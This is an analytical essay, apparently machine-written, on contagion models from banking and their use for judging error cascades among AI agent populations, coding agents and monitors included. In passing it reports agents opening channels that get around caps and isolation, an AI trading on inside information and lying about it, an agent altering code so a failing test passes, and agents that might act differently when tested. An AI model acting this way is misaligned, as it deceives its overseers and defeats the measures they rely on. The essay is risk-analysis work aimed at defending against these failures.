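The measured degree has fallen by 70% while reach has risen fivefold. To bring the average back below 1, readers of the file would have to be at least 13 times less likely to adopt a claim than direct partners are. The file also gives 50 agents a new common source of exposure, but it lets the operator filter messages in a single place, so an operator who knows about the file may be better off than before the cap. The danger is that an operator who looks only at the number of partners will miss the rise in reach.

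None of the agent experiments covered so far imposed such a cap. The closest case is the shared channel that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents opened in July 2026, but those agents were not responding to a metric.

### Responses that are the point of the measure

A response undermines a risk measure when it lowers the score without lowering the risk. Regulators want a bank with a high score to raise capital, and most would be glad if it permanently shrank the business that made it dangerous. The staff who checked their agents more carefully after a bad forecast were also responding as intended. But banks' derivatives rose again in the first quarter, so much of the year-end fall in their scores was cosmetic.

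Averaging a risk measure over time makes it harder for a bank to lower its reported figure with a brief cut in exposure. Suppose a bank holds 100 in derivatives all year and cuts them to 80 for the last five of 250 trading days. A year-end reading records 80, and a daily average records 99.6. To report an average of 80, the bank would have to hold about 80 all year. Evidence for this effect comes from another rule, the leverage ratio. Naylor and colleagues describe a study by Aldasoro and colleagues, who found that EU banks, which could report quarter-end figures, withdrew from repo markets at the end of the quarter far more than banks that had to report daily averages.

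Choosing the measurement date at random works in a similar way. If the supervisor afterwards picks one trading day from the year, a five-day dip has a 2% chance of including it. An operator of AI agents could inspect message logs from randomly chosen hours, which takes less work than reading all of them.

Smoother penalties reduce the reward for small adjustments. At a threshold, a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets saves €5 billion in capital by lowering its score by one point. If the surcharge rose evenly at the same overall rate, one point would save €50 million.

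Some risk measures are easy to game however often they are calculated. Value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss that a bank exceeds on one day in 100. If the bank sells insurance against an event that happens on 0.9% of days, that position by itself has a value-at-risk of zero, however large the payout. Averaging value-at-risk over the year would not reveal the risk. A measure that includes the size of the worst losses would, and the bank could lower it only by giving up the position or hedging it.

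Static cascade models offer a similar choice of risk measures for agents. Agents can easily change their number of partners without changing the risk. A direct test of the branching parameter is harder to game, because changing one agent's answer reveals its influence along whatever route that influence takes. However, the test measures only the routes in use at the time, and an agent that recognised the test could behave differently.

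### Did the operator respond, or the agent?

Banks subject to the rule respond to it themselves, but with AI agents the company, the agent, or both may respond, and the remedy depends on which of them does.

A company that must keep each agent below a cap can split one agent into two, each with half the partners. It can also relabel an agent as a tool, or reduce traffic on the days when a regulator checks. Banks use similar tactics at year-end, and fines, averaging and random inspection should work here for the same reasons.

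An agent may get around a cap without any such motive, because its instructions reward finishing a task and the cap is in the way. Danielsson says that regulation normally concerns an authority and an institution, but that AI adds a third party, which does not care about punishment or a lost bonus. Danielsson cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which an AI told to obey securities law and maximise profits traded on inside information and lied about it. The AI broke a rule rather than gaming a metric, but the experiment shows that an operator's instruction may not determine what the agent does.

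Danielsson concludes that nobody knows how to give AI the right incentives. An operator can do things a bank supervisor can't, such as block a tool, inspect every message or replace the model. But if developers retrain an agent by keeping the versions with the fewest measured partners, they may select those that are best at using routes the measure leaves out, even if no version knows the measure exists.

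The logs may show whether the company or its agents responded. If connections change on the same date across one company's agents, and their configuration files change too, the company probably made the change. If agents begin to use a shared file within hours of a cap while their instructions and tools stay the same, the agents made the change themselves. Before applying a cap, an operator can check for this by running copies of the agents with and without it in a closed environment and recording which channels they open.

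## Do agent-based models do better than network models?

An agent-based model is a simulation that gives each participant explicit decision rules and computes the collective outcome. Simulating a cap on copies of the agents is one example. These models can include reactions that static cascade models leave out, such as dropping a partner or learning from a loss. But each reaction needs a rule with numerical values that often haven't been measured.

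Agent-based models and network models overlap. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) counts most network models as agent-based, because it defines agent-based models as any simulation of decision-makers who interact through prescribed rules. Gai and Kapadia's model fits this definition, although its banks' only rule is to fail when their losses exceed their equity. The practical question is how many of the participants' decisions a model has to include.

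Gai and Kapadia used a formula to estimate where large cascades become possible, mainly from a bank's equity, its lending to other banks and its average number of borrowers. Agent-based models rarely have such a formula, so modellers have to run them many times. If a system-wide cascade happens in one run out of 1,000 on average, 30 runs have a 97% chance of missing it.

### Banks that choose their loans before the crisis

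Bluhm, Faia and Krahnen (2013), in *Endogenous Banks' Networks, Cascades and Systemic Risk*, combine agent-based and network models. Their 15 banks each have deposits of 500 billion and equity of around 65 billion, but can earn different returns on illiquid assets such as bonds, from 0% to 15%.

1. Each bank divides its money between cash, loans to other banks and illiquid assets to maximise its expected profit. It must hold cash worth 10% of its deposits and equity worth 9% of its risk-weighted assets, in which an interbank loan counts for a fifth of its value.
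2. Banks with high returns want to borrow, and banks with low returns want to lend. A simulated auctioneer adjusts the interest rate until the two amounts match.
3. The program pairs lenders and borrowers whose amounts are closest. These loans are the links of the network.
4. The program applies 1,000 random shocks to this network and counts how often each bank defaults. Riskier banks then have to pay more to borrow, and all the banks choose again. This repeats until the same networks keep recurring.
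5. A shock destroys part of the banks' illiquid assets. Banks that fall below the minimum equity ratio sell such assets, which lowers the price for every bank and can force others to sell.
6. Banks that still miss the minimum default, and their lenders take losses. Steps 5 and 6 continue, without a new shock, until nobody else sells or defaults.

In the main example, five banks lend nearly all their spare money to the other ten, and nine of those ten have only one lender. One lender with equity of 62 has lent 317 to a single bank, so it would become insolvent if that bank repaid less than about 80%. The matching rule in step 3, which Bluhm and colleagues defend as efficient and close to actual practice, causes much of this concentration. Spreading the same loans over more partners would have produced a different network and possibly different cascades.

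As the capital requirement rises in the model, the share of the system's assets held by defaulting banks first grows, then shrinks once the requirement passes about 10%. On a fixed network, extra equity would only make banks safer, but in this model the requirement also changes who lends to whom. According to Bluhm and colleagues, loans cluster around a few highly indebted banks while the requirement is low. When it is high, banks hoard cash and the network becomes sparser, and at 17% they stop lending to each other.

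Once the shock arrives, however, banks can sell assets but cannot withdraw or renew loans, which end only on default. The model therefore explains which network a crisis would hit, but it does not resolve Upper's objection to modelling banks as if they do not react. Its more than a dozen parameters come partly from regulations and Deutsche Bank's balance sheet, so its results are best read as illustrations.

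### A simulation of 6,600 US banks

*Interbank Contagion* (Liu, Paddrik and colleagues, 2016), published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, models a network whose links change during the crisis. It simulates about 6,600 banks, using balance sheets and lending ratios from regulatory filings for 2001 to 2006.

In each simulated quarter, banks repay some of their loans and look for new ones to return to their usual ratios. A bank that needs money asks the largest banks first, then small banks that have lent to it before, then other small banks in order of size. Lenders score each applicant, weighting its size and past dealings equally, and a higher score makes a loan more likely. An applicant with a score of zero has about a 71% chance of a loan from a typical large bank that still has money to lend, and a 50% chance from a small one. A bank fails if its equity becomes negative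 or its cash cannot cover the payments due. Its lenders then write off all their overnight loans to it and up to 20% of their longer loans.

The simulated banks had an average of 14.8 partners in the overnight market, compared with about 15 in data on the real market. The shortcut that Upper criticised, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as possible, gave an average of 477. The simulation matched clustering less well, since real banks' partners were more often linked to each other.

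Liu and colleagues then gave the model the actual fall in US house prices from 2007, and each bank wrote down its property loans accordingly. An average of 505 banks failed, and the timing closely resembled that of the real failures. The test was conditional on the path of house prices, which a forecaster in 2006 would not have known.

The match is also weak evidence for the lending rules. Of the 505 failures, 465 were insolvencies, and most of the failed banks' losses came directly from property. Losses on loans to other failed banks made up 10% to 20% of the total in the early quarters, then shrank as banks made new loans. A model with no links between banks might have reproduced the history almost as well.

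*Interbank contagion* (Liu, Paddrik and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, compared the two methods by applying the same shock to the same starting balance sheets, once with changing links and once with a fixed network. The fixed network overestimated failures by nearly 20% on average. The lending rule does not include a borrower's losses or equity, so the difference probably came mostly from loans expiring and failed banks leaving the market, not from lenders spotting weak borrowers.

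| | Gai and Kapadia | Bluhm and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 1,000 | 15 | About 6,600 |
| How links form | At random | Banks maximise profit | Banks follow a scoring rule |
| Links during the crisis | Fixed | Fixed | Change every quarter |
| Asset prices | Fall when failed banks sell | Fall when stressed banks sell | Follow real house prices |
| Finding the critical point | Formula | Repeated simulation | Repeated simulation |

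The banks in this simulation do not learn. Paddrik, Liu and colleagues (2018) added learning to a model of the same size in *An Agent-Based Approach to Interbank Market Lending Decisions and Risk Implications*. Their banks use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that worked well.

### The case for agent-based models, and what it leaves out

The best-known argument for agent-based models in economics responds to the 2008 crisis. *The economy needs agent-based modelling* (Farmer and Foley, 2009) argues that governments relied on two types of model, "both with fatal flaws". Statistical models fitted to past data forecast well only while conditions stay much the same. Equilibrium models assume an economy so orderly that a crisis like that of 2008 cannot arise. In a passage that Sethi (2010) quotes, Farmer and Foley argue that agent-based simulations can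 handle a far wider range of nonlinear behaviour and let policymakers test policies on an artificial economy.

They were criticising models of whole economies. Static cascade models are already nonlinear, since a tiny shock can bring down every bank, so nonlinearity does not favour agent-based models over them. The stronger argument is that agent-based models can represent reactions. Borsos and colleagues describe a Bank of England simulation in which faster trading by high-frequency traders made flash crashes more common, while automatic trading halts made them smaller and rarer. A map of who lends to whom could not have been used to study these effects.

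But modellers have to choose the rules for these reactions, and data may not show whether they chose well. Liu and colleagues varied the two parameters of their lending rule widely, one at a time, and the average number of links per bank stayed between 20.6 and 22.8. They took this as a sign that the model is robust, but it also means that the number of links alone is not enough to identify the banks' lending rule.

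This matters most when rules that give the same results in calm times give different results in a crisis. Suppose 1% of an agent's partners fail in a typical month, and the agent loses about 2% of its links. It might be dropping every failed partner and losing another 1% of its links by chance, or ignoring failures and losing 2% by chance. If 30% of its partners failed at once, it would lose about 31% of its links under the first rule and only 2% under the second. A modeller could tell these rules apart using logs of which partners had failed, but not using the monthly totals alone.

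Other parameters have the opposite problem, because tiny changes in them transform the outcome. *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (2015) builds on a small simulated economy in which slight changes to some parameters caused sharp jumps in output, unemployment or inflation. Static cascade models are just as sensitive near their critical point, but they have few parameters, so it is easier to find the one responsible. Borsos and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an outcome back to a particular rule in a large agent-based model takes a long time, and that calibration is hard when data are scarce.

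### Tests on data the models had not seen

Crises are rare, so modellers have few chances to check their predictions. The best results for agent-based models come from forecasts of whole economies. Borsos and colleagues report that a model of Austria by Poledna and colleagues could compete with standard statistical and equilibrium models on data not used to build it. Hommes and Poledna extended it to the euro area and tested it on the financial crisis, the sovereign debt crisis and the COVID-19 recession. Its forecasts were generally significantly better than those of the standard models. Three crises is a small sample, though, because a model with an even chance of doing well on each would do well on all three one time in eight.

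These forecasts did not concern contagion between banks and were not compared with those of network models. *Using Network Interbank Contagion in Bank Default Prediction* (Doyle, 2020) tested the network approach. Doyle used a version of DebtRank, a model in which distress spreads before any bank defaults, to estimate how much equity each US bank would lose through its loans to other banks. He then tested whether this score helped predict which banks failed in the first quarter of 2010, using data from the previous four quarters. He trained the prediction models on a third of the banks, tuned them on another third and tested them on the rest. The contagion score was highly informative, often more so than standard measures such as capital ratios.

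It is less clear that the network explains this success. Doyle did not know who had lent to whom and assumed that banks spread their lending evenly. Under this assumption, all banks have nearly the same mix of borrowers, so the same defaults cost each bank about the same percentage of its interbank loans. A bank's score therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of those loans to its equity, which a modeller can calculate from its balance sheet. The test also covers only one quarter, and it shows which banks were vulnerable rather than how large a cascade would be.

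### When the participants are language models

Economists have begun to consider using language models to represent people in their simulations. Borsos and colleagues suggest that with AI agents, modellers could avoid specifying every behavioural rule in advance. They cite work by Coletta and colleagues on how well language models imitate people's departures from rational choice. Such a simulation will be inaccurate if the models imitate people poorly.

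When the population of interest consists of language-model agents, the simulation can run the same model with the same instructions instead of imitating the agents. This weakens two of the objections to agent-based modelling. The modeller can measure the response function instead of inventing it, as Baumann and Starnini did. An operator can also put copies of the agents through thousands of crises, so crises need not be rare.

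But the measurement can go out of date without anyone noticing, because a provider may update the model, an operator may reword a prompt, and agents accumulate memories. Near the critical point, even a small change in the agents' responses can greatly enlarge a cascade.

An operator can look for such changes by repeating part of the measurement after each update. If the old version adopted a false claim with probability 0.15, about 9,000 queries to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.165, whereas a full measurement took two million queries per post. Fresh copies would not show the effect of memory, so the operator would also need to test copies that carry the memories of agents in use.

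A simulation also contains only the actions the modeller allows. For example, a simulation that followed the design of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation would have kept the agents apart. Running the real agents with their real tools avoids this problem only if the test environment has the same openings as the actual one.

The most convincing check would be to compare a simulated population with a deployed one, which none of the experiments in earlier sections did. An operator could record the simulation's forecast in advance and compare it with the message logs. The forecast should state how often cascades of each size will occur, since El and colleagues found that groups with identical starting conditions often ended in different states.

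### When the simpler model is enough

A static network model is not enough to evaluate a permanent rule, because participants rearrange their links in response to it, as in the linking games. It is also not enough when participants withdraw from one another while a failure is spreading, unless the modeller can add that reaction as a fixed behavioural rule.

A static network model is more suitable for the period just after a failure, before many links have changed. Even over the seven years that Liu and colleagues simulated, holding the links fixed raised the number of failures by less than 20%. Replacing the balance sheets of 2001 to 2006 with those of 2011 to 2014 had a larger effect, lowering failures by about a quarter, to 370. A fixed network with current data may therefore be more accurate than an adaptive model with old data.

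An operator can also check whether the reactions that a static model leaves out could change its answer. Suppose the model gives a reproduction number of 0.4 for a population of AI agents. Agents that drop failed partners would only lower it. If agents could at most double their number of contacts during an incident, and each contact remained equally risky, it would rise to no more than 0.8. Errors die out in every case, so the operator does not need to know how the agents choose partners. If the static figure were 0.7, the same doubling would give 1.4, and the operator would have to find out how many new contacts the agents actually make.

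## Do network models give risk numbers that can be acted on?

An operator who sees a reproduction number of 0.4 and leaves a population of agents alone is trusting that number. An estimate is actionable if it is accurate and stable enough to set a limit, rank interventions or trigger a response. A number from a network model has to pass four tests to qualify:

1. Someone has observed the network instead of assuming it.
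2. Someone has measured the probability that a failure crosses a link.
3. The model's predictions have held up on new cases, which the modeller did not use to build it.
4. The number stays valid after people act on it.

Software development is a good place to look for such a number, because coding agents leave detailed records of what they changed and when.

### Faults that pass between code changes

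Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared collection of files called a repository. Reviewers usually look at one pull request at a time. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, asks when a fault in one pull request would spread to others open at the same time.

In Russo's hypothetical example, a change to a billing program wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period. A second agent, working on the same file, has written a function that counts the days in a period. The first change makes the second agent's test fail, and the agent makes it pass by leaving out the last day too, so the function now reports 30 days for March. Undoing the first change would not correct this, because the second change contains its own copy of the mistake, and a third could copy the mistake from the second.

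Russo links two changes if they were open at the same time and modified at least one common file. A fault crosses a link, with probability q, if the second change takes in the faulty code, builds the mistake into its own content, and gets past review and automatic tests. On a random network with the same degrees, the fault sustains itself if q is above the threshold

1/κ, where κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

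k is the number of links a change has, and κ is the average number of further links a fault reaches after crossing one. This is the threshold for an epidemic with immunity on a fixed random network, with q in place of T.

Suppose one large change modifies nine files, and nine other open changes each modify a different one of those files. The large change has nine links and the others have one each. The average degree is 1.8, but κ is 4, so the threshold is 25%. If the ten changes instead form a ring, each overlapping with two others, the average degree is 2 but κ is 1, and the fault cannot sustain itself at any q.

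Russo applied the formula to 33,105 pull requests that AI agents had written in 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. A randomly chosen pull request overlapped with about 2.6 others, while one at the end of a random link overlapped with about 108 more. Most repositories had no overlapping pull requests, or too few to define a threshold. Among the other 472, the median threshold was 56%, but 13 had thresholds below 5% and held 42.5% of all the pull requests. The model predicts that in these 13 repositories, a fault that crossed 5% of links would sustain itself. The lowest threshold was 0.35%.

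A single company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in the 13 repositories, so the result largely describes how people use that product.

### What is missing from the threshold

Russo did not measure q. In a pilot, Russo replayed 20 pairs of overlapping changes after adding a fault to one change in each pair. Russo could reconstruct 17 of the pairs, but none gave a usable measurement, because the agents had written their changes before the faults were added and so could not react to them.

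We can't tell how much code is at risk from the threshold without knowing q. None of the repositories is above its threshold if q is 0.3%, but all 13 are if q is 5%, and together they account for more than two fifths of the agent-written changes.

The gap looks possible to close. Russo suggests planting a fault, letting an agent update its work and finish its own task, and then checking whether the agent's change is still wrong after the original fault is gone. If no fault crossed in 59 independent trials, an operator could be 95% confident that q, the chance of a fault crossing a link, was below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that q was below 0.35% would take about 855 trials without a crossing. Both figures assume that every link has the same q, but Russo expects q to vary with the type of file.

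The network is only partly observed. Version histories record which files each change modified, which is better evidence than most models of AI agents have. But Russo's data omit changes written by people and faults that spread when one file uses code from another. They also combine links from different times into one network. Suppose changes A, B and C touch the same file one after another, each overlapping only with the next. If changes pick up faults from merged code, a fault in A can reach B and then C, but a fault in C can reach neither A nor B, since both have already closed. The formula treats spread in both directions alike. The largest number of links for any change was 731, although no repository had more than 139 changes open at once.

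Russo checked the formula against simulations on generated networks. The simulated threshold was always higher than the formula's, by 21% on networks of 30,000 changes modelled on the real data. This tests the mathematics, but Russo has not yet tested the thresholds on new cases by comparing them with faults that spread in real repositories. A sharp rise in failures as more agents work at once would not confirm the model, because overloaded reviewers would produce the same pattern. Russo proposes comparing repositories with similar review capacity but different patterns of overlap. If the threshold model is right, failures should start rising sharply at different levels of concurrent work in these repositories.

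Russo also gives a reason to doubt that a measured q would stay accurate. An agent can respond differently to the same link after new messages, test results or actions of its own. It can also open new routes, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026. A measured probability "may therefore describe a connection that has since changed". The model also assumes that agents do not respond strategically to being measured.

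The people in charge could also make the number misleading. Russo suggests splitting the files that cause the most overlap. If ten open changes all edit one file, κ is 8 and the threshold is 12.5%. If a team splits the file into five, each edited by two of the changes, κ falls to zero and the model shows no risk of sustained spread. But if the code in each file still depends on the other four, a fault can still pass between them. Like the cap on partners, the split would improve κ without necessarily reducing the risk.

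### Models of agents that exchange messages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, study errors in teams of agents that read one another's messages. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim passes it to each reader with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. The error grows at first if

β × ρ/δ > 1

where ρ is the spectral radius of the message graph, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. If all n agents read one another, ρ is n − 1. If a coordinator exchanges messages with m workers, ρ is √m.

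To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one agent in a team of five a random codeword and tracked which others repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each type of network. The fitted curves followed the data closely, but each fit used four points to set two parameters and was judged on those same points. Agents may also repeat a codeword more or less readily than they accept a false claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted logs in which the error had a meaning, most of the fits were much looser.

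The ratio βρ/δ is unstable because agents almost never dropped the codeword, which left δ close to zero. When all five agents read one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, which gives a ratio of 59 even though the first agent had only four others to convince. If δ were 0.015, the ratio would be 99. For the team with a coordinator, the fitted δ was zero, so the ratio is undefined. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether βρ is larger than δ when δ is close to zero.

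This check fails for one of their own networks. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, the spectral radius ρ is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth, however large β is. Yet 92% of the agents in the chain had the codeword by the last round. The spectral radius shows whether an error can keep circulating, which requires loops, but in a short chain an error does its damage by passing through once. Many working systems of agents are pipelines of this kind, so the criterion can give false reassurance where it is easiest to apply. Xie and colleagues describe it as "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

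*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe behaviour in epidemic terms. One agent deviates without prompting from another, others adopt its approach, and affected agents eventually correct themselves or an operator stops them.

In their tests, agents seldom caused harm on ordinary tasks but often continued unsafe work that another agent appeared to have started. The researchers prepared that work themselves, and each test covered a single handoff. They also found paths through which supposedly separate agents could communicate, but did not determine how often agents use them. They therefore define a reproduction number without estimating it, and say that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments on whole populations.

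The account is still useful as a warning that a low failure rate among agents tested alone is weak evidence of how a population will behave. The low rate is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues calculate that no failures in 20 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Can platform logs supply the transmission probability?

Logs from public platforms provide far more cases than laboratory experiments do. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) found 10,323 cascades in an archive of Moltbook, nearly all of them memes or repeated pieces of text, and estimated in two ways how exposure affects adoption.

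In the first analysis, the probability of adoption rose from about 1% after one exposure to 9% after ten, then levelled off. In the second, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. The two results may be compatible, since the agents most inclined to adopt could do so early, leaving the more resistant ones. But the results imply opposite choices for an operator deciding whether to limit repeated messages. Neither analysis separates influence from similarity between agents.

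The responses that Baumann and Starnini measured directly predicted cascades in simulated populations with fixed links, but a good model of each agent does not guarantee good forecasts of the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 runs from the experiments in which El and colleagues had groups of 32 agents exchange opinions. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings. It improved forecasts of the whole group less consistently, depending on what had changed between the old cases and the new ones.

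A model can predict one round well and still forecast the group badly, because it uses its prediction for each round as the input for the next. An error that hardly matters in one round can therefore change where the group forecast ends up. Itkin also shows why testing on new cases matters. In earlier tests, information about past opinions had opposite effects on forecasts for two language models. When Itkin fixed the method in advance and tried 24 new statements, that contrast did not reappear in forecasts made from the starting state. For one of the two language models, a very simple formula fitted to the first three rounds beat the network model.

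### Small errors near the critical point

Raising R from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the expected size of a cascade, 1/(1 − R), from 10 to 100. The table shows the effect of a 0.06 error in the estimate of R, which is about the uncertainty that remains after recording 1,000 failures.

| Estimated R | Expected size | Expected size if R is really 0.06 lower | Expected size if R is really 0.06 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
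| 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 9.1 | No limit |

An error that makes an estimate of 0.95 almost useless for forecasting damage hardly matters at 0.70. This is a reason to set limits well below the critical point, where a rough estimate is good enough, although operators then lose the useful connections they could have had between 0.70 and 1.

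Even an exact R can give the wrong size if the modeller ignores where failures begin. The formula assumes that the first failure has as many chances to spread as later ones. In Russo's data, a fault that starts in a random change meets only 2.6 links on average, and the expected size becomes

1 + q⟨k⟩/(1 − qκ)

Pooling the figures for all the repositories gives an expected cascade size of 1.2 changes at an R of 0.90 and 3.4 at an R of 0.99. At 0.99, the simple formula would overstate the average damage about thirtyfold. The average can be as low as 3.4 even if a few cascades are very large, because most faults begin in changes that overlap with few others or none.

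### Bank supervisors use contagion numbers

Bank supervisors already use contagion models. In 2025, the European Central Bank added one to the regular EU-wide stress test, which on its own treats banks separately. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 96 banks and 21,000 investment funds, built largely from supervisory reports of who owes what to whom. The network includes insurers only as national totals.

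The model applies the stress test's losses and then works in rounds. Institutions absorb losses from the previous round's defaults, those with spare cash lend to those without, and those that still need cash sell assets, which lowers prices for everyone. The rounds stop when new losses are close to zero. The initial shock lowered banks' core capital by 239 basis points (2.39% of risk-weighted assets). Contagion lowered it by another 29 basis points, adding 12% to the initial loss. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the contagion loss is €2.9 billion.

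At the Bank of England, Covi and Skrinjaric (2025) estimate that the average UK bank has a 0.7% chance of defaulting within a year, and that about a third of this risk comes from amplification, including banks' own reactions. In the Bank's annual stress test, regulators also use a model of the links between seven large UK lenders (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017). The model showed that in two periods after the crisis, changes in how equity was spread among the banks made contagion losses worse, even though their combined equity was stable or growing.

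Supervisors who lack records of individual loans can simulate many networks that fit the totals they have. Hałaj and Kok (2013) did this in *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks* and found that contagion substantially reduced the banks' average solvency in only a small percentage of the simulated networks. This agrees with Upper's conclusion that contagious defaults are unlikely but possible. A range of results shows the uncertainty better than a single figure from one guessed network. But the percentage of networks with substantial contagion can be read as a probability only if the simulation produces each kind of network about as often as it would occur in reality.

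These numbers are estimates of what would happen in a given scenario if institutions followed the model's rules. The scenario never occurs, so no one can check them. The 29 points also depend on uncertain inputs. Grassi and colleagues calculate that if banks had hedged 10 percentage points less of their market risk, they would have lost another 40 basis points of capital, more than the whole effect of contagion. The network shows positions at the end of 2024, and some banks temporarily shrink their links at year-end.

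The supervisors use the results cautiously. In *2025 MaSTER Macroprudential Stress Test Extension Report*, Assenmacher, Couaillier and Shaw (2026) present them as support for decisions on tightening or loosening system-wide requirements. In *Beyond the single bank*, Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw (2025) conclude that the results support a careful approach to banks' capital buffers, but warn that they depend on the chosen channels of contagion and cover only some of the risks. An extra 12% is a reason not to lower the buffers, but it is too imprecise to determine how large they should be.

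| | Network observed | Transmission measured | Checked on new cases | Valid after people act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo | Shared files only | No | No | Untested |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, in small teams they built | For a codeword | No | Re-estimated after a change |
| Wu and colleagues | Possible paths only | For one handoff | No | Untested |
| Baumann and Starnini | Yes, in networks they built | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Untested |
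| Grassi and colleagues | Mostly | Estimated by a statistical model | No | Untested |

The bank model's advantage over the models of AI agents is mainly its data, since banks have to report their exposures.

### Rankings are sturdier than magnitudes

A model may misjudge the size of risks and still rank them correctly, and many decisions need only the ranking. When Russo counted only overlaps in code files, leaving out documentation and settings, the pooled κ fell from 107.6 to 25.7, which roughly quadruples the threshold. But ten of the 13 repositories stayed below 5%, and those ten still held 41.2% of the changes. A team deciding which repositories need closer review would have chosen nearly the same ones with either count. None of the simpler activity measures Russo tried identified the 13.

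Xie and colleagues' theory also identified the right agent to watch but badly underestimated the difference between agents. In a team of one coordinator and three workers, it predicts that the coordinator is about 1.7 times as effective a starting point for an error as a worker. In two such systems, errors that began with the coordinator spread 6.3 and 10.3 times as far as errors that began with a worker.

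They also tried filters that check claims before passing them on. For one team, the margin by which βρ exceeds δ fell from 0.65 without a filter to 0.07 with the strictest one, and the final share of agents holding the false claim fell from 80% to 4%. The criterion predicted growth in both cases because the margin stayed positive, but the case with the larger margin did end with the larger share.

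*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents. In the original experiment, an invitation reached 13 agents. A simplified model could not reproduce that number because the real acquaintance network was not available. In the model, the invitation reached about 7 agents if they had four acquaintances on average and about 19 if they had ten. When every informed agent could talk to every other agent, it always reached all 25, which showed that limited acquaintance had kept the invitation from spreading further in the original experiment.

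Rankings can also mislead. In the example with one large change that overlaps with nine small ones, adding an overlap between two of the small ones gives a fault an extra route. Yet κ falls from 4 to 3.8 and the threshold rises from 25% to 26%, so a ranking by threshold would count the added overlap as an improvement. Russo's ranking assumes that faults cross links equally often everywhere. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 96% of the overlap is in documentation and files that control automatic testing. If faults seldom pass through these files, that repository may not belong at the top of the ranking.

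An operator can test a ranking for this kind of weakness by repeating it under different assumptions. Hałaj and Kok did something similar when they built an index of the most dangerous banks that takes less computation, and found that it broadly agreed with their simulated networks. A bank or repository that stays near the top under several sets of assumptions is a sensible place to spend a limited supervision budget, even if nobody knows how large a cascade it would cause.

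### Guidance for multi-agent deployments

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also use network ideas qualitatively in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, their guidance for organisations that control all the agents they deploy. Their list of failure modes includes cascading failures, in which agents pass on and reinforce one another's errors, and "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They offer a toolkit rather than a formula, and advise organisations to check whether an assessment measures what it is meant to and matches real outcomes, and to combine simulations with data from use as they widen the deployment in stages.

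*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who has authority over the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The further a deployment moves from single control, the fewer safeguards an organisation can apply by itself.

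How far anyone could get with the four tests depends on the same division. A company that runs every agent can read all the logs, plant harmless errors to measure transmission, and repeat the measurement after each change. Companies that share a platform each see only their own part of the network, so they would have to pool their logs to calculate a reproduction number for the whole. On the open internet, an organisation can measure how its own agents respond to a false claim and can limit what they accept, but it cannot count the agents that the claim will reach next.
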